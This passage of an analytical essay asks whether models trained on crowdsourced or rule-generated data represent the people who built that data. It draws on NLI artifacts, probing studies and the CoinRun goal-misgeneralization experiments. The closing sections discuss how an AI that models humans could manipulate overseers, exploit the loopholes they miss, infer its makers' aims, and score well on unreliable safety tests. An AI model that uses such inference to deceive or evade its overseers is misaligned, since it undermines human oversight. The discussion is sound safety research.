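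BERT trained on the program's output would differ from BERT trained on the workers' sentences, because BERT uses word order. To produce the same model, the program would have to reproduce word order too, and for a large language model it would have to reproduce nearly everything about how the workers wrote. One may then doubt that the program has "nobody behind it". Still, a generator that matches every statistic a learner uses will produce the same model as the workers did, so we can't tell from a high score whether the dataset had a builder.

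The thought experiment doesn't show that the model lacks an idea of a builder. Someone who reads a convincing letter written by a program will still picture a person writing it, even though no person did. To find out what the model represents, researchers have to use other evidence, such as how it handles new cases or how its behavior changes when they alter its internal activations.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested sources that were only random strings, with nobody behind them. They replaced famous people's names with random aliases and trained a language model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements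 with the other never did. In a second round of training, the model saw only new statements, with no questions. When tested, it relied more on the new statements that began with the reliable string. The effect was small but statistically significant, and larger in bigger models.

The model had learned which source was reliable, and this changed what it learned next. That is more than associating a word with a label, and it supports a version of the source reading. But both "sources" were strings that a program had assigned, so the model could do this without representing a person.

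### The same purpose in new words

Suppose a worker who used to write "sleeping" in her contradictions gets tired of the word. She still needs captions that are certainly false and still wants to finish quickly, so she now writes that the man is under anaesthetic or that the woman is at the bottom of a lake. A model that had learned why she wrote "sleeping" would predict captions of this sort, whereas a model that had learned only the word would have no basis for predicting them.

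The test has to hide the premise, because a model that is given the premise can infer, without modelling the worker, that a woman at the bottom of a lake is not selling bamboo sticks.

Even then, the result could be hard to interpret. A pretrained model has learned that anaesthetic and sleep have similar meanings, so it could extend the old association to the new word. It could also learn that contradictions tend to describe states that rule out most activities. This regularity concerns meanings instead of words, and it would lead to most of the same predictions as the worker's purpose. A change in her circumstances would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If the researchers start paying her by the hour, she has less reason to choose the quickest falsehood. A model that predicts from her purposes should take this into account, but a model that only associates sleep with contradiction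 can't.

Existing NLI results don't separate these possibilities. Hypothesis-only models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than chance on ANLI, but ANLI's writers had both a new purpose, fooling a model, and new wording. BERT transferred very well from human-written to GPT-4-written hypotheses, but GPT-4 was given the same assignment as the crowdworkers and its hypotheses showed many of the same habits.

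In the closest experiment, reported in *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote 120 messages to a chatbot in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Half of the senders want recognition and half want criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words, and only an earlier clause reveals what the sender wants. Kwon trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using seven of eight pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the eighth. The probe was right 100% of the time at the best layer, while a classifier that counted words scored 48%, about chance.

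Word counts are a weak baseline because they can't detect synonyms. "Be blunt" and a request to point out flaws mean nearly the same thing, so the probe might have picked up only the meaning of the request. A harder version answers part of this objection by having the sender mention only, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in a portfolio. Probes on six models identified the likely wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. The models had evidently used a person's situation to infer, to some extent, what that person wanted.

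Although Qwen represented the wish, it did not always act on it, and it offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition. When Kwon added a direction associated with that wish to Qwen's activations, the share of suitable replies rose from 65% to 98%. The link between the probe and the behaviour is somewhat indirect, because the direction that worked came from a later layer than the one where the probe did best, and a simpler direction from that earlier layer did not work.

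All this concerns a sender who is addressing the model and whose wishes affect what counts as a good reply. A crowdworker who writes a contradiction is not addressing the model and says nothing about her reasons. Kwon's results make it more plausible that a language model could represent her purpose, but they don't show that one does.

### Levels generated by rule

CoinRun is a simple video game used to train AI agents. A program generates each level by rule, so the training data contains no sentences written by people. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

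The agents became good at the game. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps got it by accident in 55.5%.

The levels contained no human text or subject matter, yet the agent's behaviour still reflected a human decision. The agent did not learn the goal its designers intended, which was to collect coins. This is perhaps the clearest case of a learner acquiring a designer's habit without the designer's aim. The agent had little chance of doing better, since running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level. A person would probably have gone for the coin, but only because people know what coins are for in games.

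Langosco and colleagues weakened the habit by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, which made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught agents to find it anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept using that location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

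### The case for the builder reading

The best argument for the builder reading starts from what it takes to predict text well. Andreas describes writing as a chain. A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention, and produces text that serves it:

p(text) = Σ p(beliefs, desires) × p(intention | beliefs, desires) × p(text | intention)

where the sum runs over all the combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model sees only the text. But what a writer has said so far is evidence about the writer's beliefs and aims, and these are a guide to what comes next, so a model that represents them will predict better.

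Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets even where they conflict. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its author believes. He trained a small network to predict the next proposition in 10,000 such articles, without labelling the articles by author. Partway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

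Real chess games provide similar evidence. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games. Nothing in its input said how good the players were. A probe could nevertheless tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then added a "skill" direction to the model's activations and had it play against a chess program:

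| Starting position | Win rate, unaltered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The unaltered model may have played badly after the random moves because they looked like weak players' moves, and it predicted what such players would do next. The model's estimate of skill affects what it does, and a player's skill explains many different moves. The probes on Liu and He's image network could not establish that the identity of a picture's collection affects what that network does.

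A model can imitate a person's mistakes without losing the knowledge needed to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' chess moves given their ratings. They chose positions where it predicted a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy whatever the rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. By analogy, an NLI model could represent both how two sentences are related and what a hurried worker would have written. Maia-2 doesn't have to infer the player's rating, though, because the rating is part of its input.

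Language models can also take a person's motives into account. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between two numbers of dots, then revise the estimate after learning another player's number. The models moved less towards that number if the other player had offered it as advice than if the models had secretly observed it. They also moved less if the players were competing. In other tests, the prompt stated who was recommending a product and what they stood to gain. There, the judgements of models that don't reason before answering correlated above 0.9 with people's.

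Large language models therefore have much of what the builder reading requires. Their training data covers crowdwork and exam writing, and they can connect motives to what people say. Modelling the builder would also help them learn. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) cites research in which examples chosen by a teacher helped people most when they knew a teacher had chosen them. A learner who knows that an example was meant to be helpful can ask why the teacher picked it over another.

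One good reply is that the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia are just three lists of propositions. If three random generators had produced the articles from the same lists, training would have produced the same network, so the result supports the source reading better than the builder reading. Another is that skill at chess is a property of a person but not a purpose, and the model might represent it as the average quality of the moves so far. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer partial and approximate versions of a writer's beliefs and aims.

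Language models that can reason about motives don't always do so. When Wu and colleagues replaced the tidy scenarios with 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube, the correlation between the models' judgments and a rational model of how far to trust a speaker fell below 0.2. It rose substantially when the prompt drew attention to intentions and incentives. A training example resembles the advertisements more than the scenarios, since it doesn't include what the worker earned.

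Models can likewise represent information about authors without using it. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes could tell from models' activations whether a person or an AI had written a text, but the models' own answers did not reflect the difference, and some leaned the wrong way. The cues were mostly ordinary features of vocabulary and style, and properties that marked AI text in one collection could mark human text in another. Stronger models may do better, as the title of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests, but telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text still only identifies its source.

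The case that a model represents the person behind a habit is much weaker for a small classifier trained only on SNLI. Its training data contains no descriptions of crowdwork, and every worker had the same assignment, so representing the worker's purpose would hardly improve its predictions beyond what the words already provide.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

An experiment can distinguish the readings if they predict different results in it. Four candidates are:

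| Experiment | If the model has learned only regularities | If it represents a builder with purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Test it on a different task by the same builder | It benefits only where the old cues recur | It also benefits where the same purpose produces new cues |
| Keep the purpose, change the wording and hide the premise | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy stays above chance |
| Tell it that the writers' pay or instructions have changed | Its labels stay the same | Its labels shift towards what such writers would produce |
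| Find an internal direction for hurried writing in one dataset and add it on another | Little or no effect | It expects the shortcuts that haste produces in the new task |

To run the first experiment, a researcher could hire forty people to each write both NLI hypotheses and wrong options for science questions. A model would train on the hypotheses from twenty of them, then try to spot the wrong options written by all forty. If it did better on the twenty writers it had trained on, it would have carried something from one task to the other. That could still be the writers' preference for certain words, so a language model should first paraphrase all the options to remove individual style. Any advantage that remained would be harder to explain by surface cues. Geva and colleagues tested models on familiar writers only within a single task, where the same phrases can recur with the same labels.

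On the source reading, a model that recognises a writer from style should lose its advantage after the paraphrase, while one that represents her methods should keep some of it.

Kwon's held-out phrasings are the closest to the test of new wording, and Wu and colleagues' comparison of advice with observation is the closest to the test of changed circumstances. Karvonen's intervention is the template for the last experiment, but he added the skill direction only within a single game, so his result doesn't show that the direction would represent skill anywhere else. Each of these experiments tested part of what the builder reading requires, but none of them tested it on a dataset builder.

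With a large language model, the researcher should measure the labels it assigns rather than its comments. A model trained on text about crowdwork can explain why hurried workers write about sleep, but that doesn't show that it uses the explanation when it labels a sentence. If only comments are available, it helps to separate remarks about a prompt's origin from remarks about its purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this in its instructions for grading a model's written reasoning. The reasoning counts as recognising an intention to test only if it attributes that intention to the user. A remark that the prompt comes from a benchmark isn't enough.

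### AI without models of people

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge safety researchers to work on AI systems that don't model people. They argue that such systems are easier to audit. For example, inspectors' approval of a city transport plan means more if the system that designed it knows a lot about transport and little about what inspectors like. They also argue that a system needs a good model of human psychology to manipulate people, for instance to predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

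The essay suggests that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by rules is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Research on artifacts gives more weight to the essay's caveat about puzzles and their designers, because it shows that data can carry traces of people without being about them. OpenBookQA's questions are about science, but BERT still did better on questions by writers whose other questions it had trained on. CoinRun has neither people nor text, but its agents still learned where the designers put the coin.

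These traces matter for audits even on the regularity reading. The essay compares a student who learns the material with one who studies past tests, whose score is a weaker measure of what the student knows. A model trained on SNLI is like the second student, because the same workers wrote its training examples and its test. Its score can overstate its ability even if it has no idea of the workers. If the people who build an AI's training tasks also build its safety tests, those tests could be unreliable for the same reason, and having other people write them under different instructions would help.

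Manipulation is another matter. Knowing that the coin is on the right, or that contradictions mention sleep, is of no obvious use for deceiving anyone. A system would first have to get from such traces to what its makers want or overlook:

P(aim | trace) ∝ P(aim) × P(trace | aim)

P(aim) is how common an aim is among the people who might have built the task, and P(trace | aim) is how likely someone with that aim is to leave this trace. Both are facts about people, and a language model trained on the internet has learned a good deal about them, so it might combine that knowledge with the traces in a dataset. A system that has only played generated levels has learned almost nothing about either.

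Two years after the essay, Garrabrant debated the proposal with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a system that does physics needs to know far less about them than one that does marketing, even if people give the feedback in both cases. Garrabrant was more worried about the feedback, especially when people judge how the system reasons and not just its results. Artifacts suggest another route, since a builder's habits can enter through the examples a system learns from, whatever the task and whoever gives the feedback.

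How much a system could learn this way would depend on how many tasks it saw. Aims that lead to the same choices in one task may lead to different ones in another, so a large collection by the same designers would reveal more about them than any single game. But some aims leave no trace in the tasks. One designer might want agents that collect coins, and put the coin at the right-hand end without thinking about its position. Another might want agents that run to the right, and use the coin only to mark the finish. If both chose the same rules and rewards, their levels would be identical, and no system could infer from the levels alone which aim its designer had.
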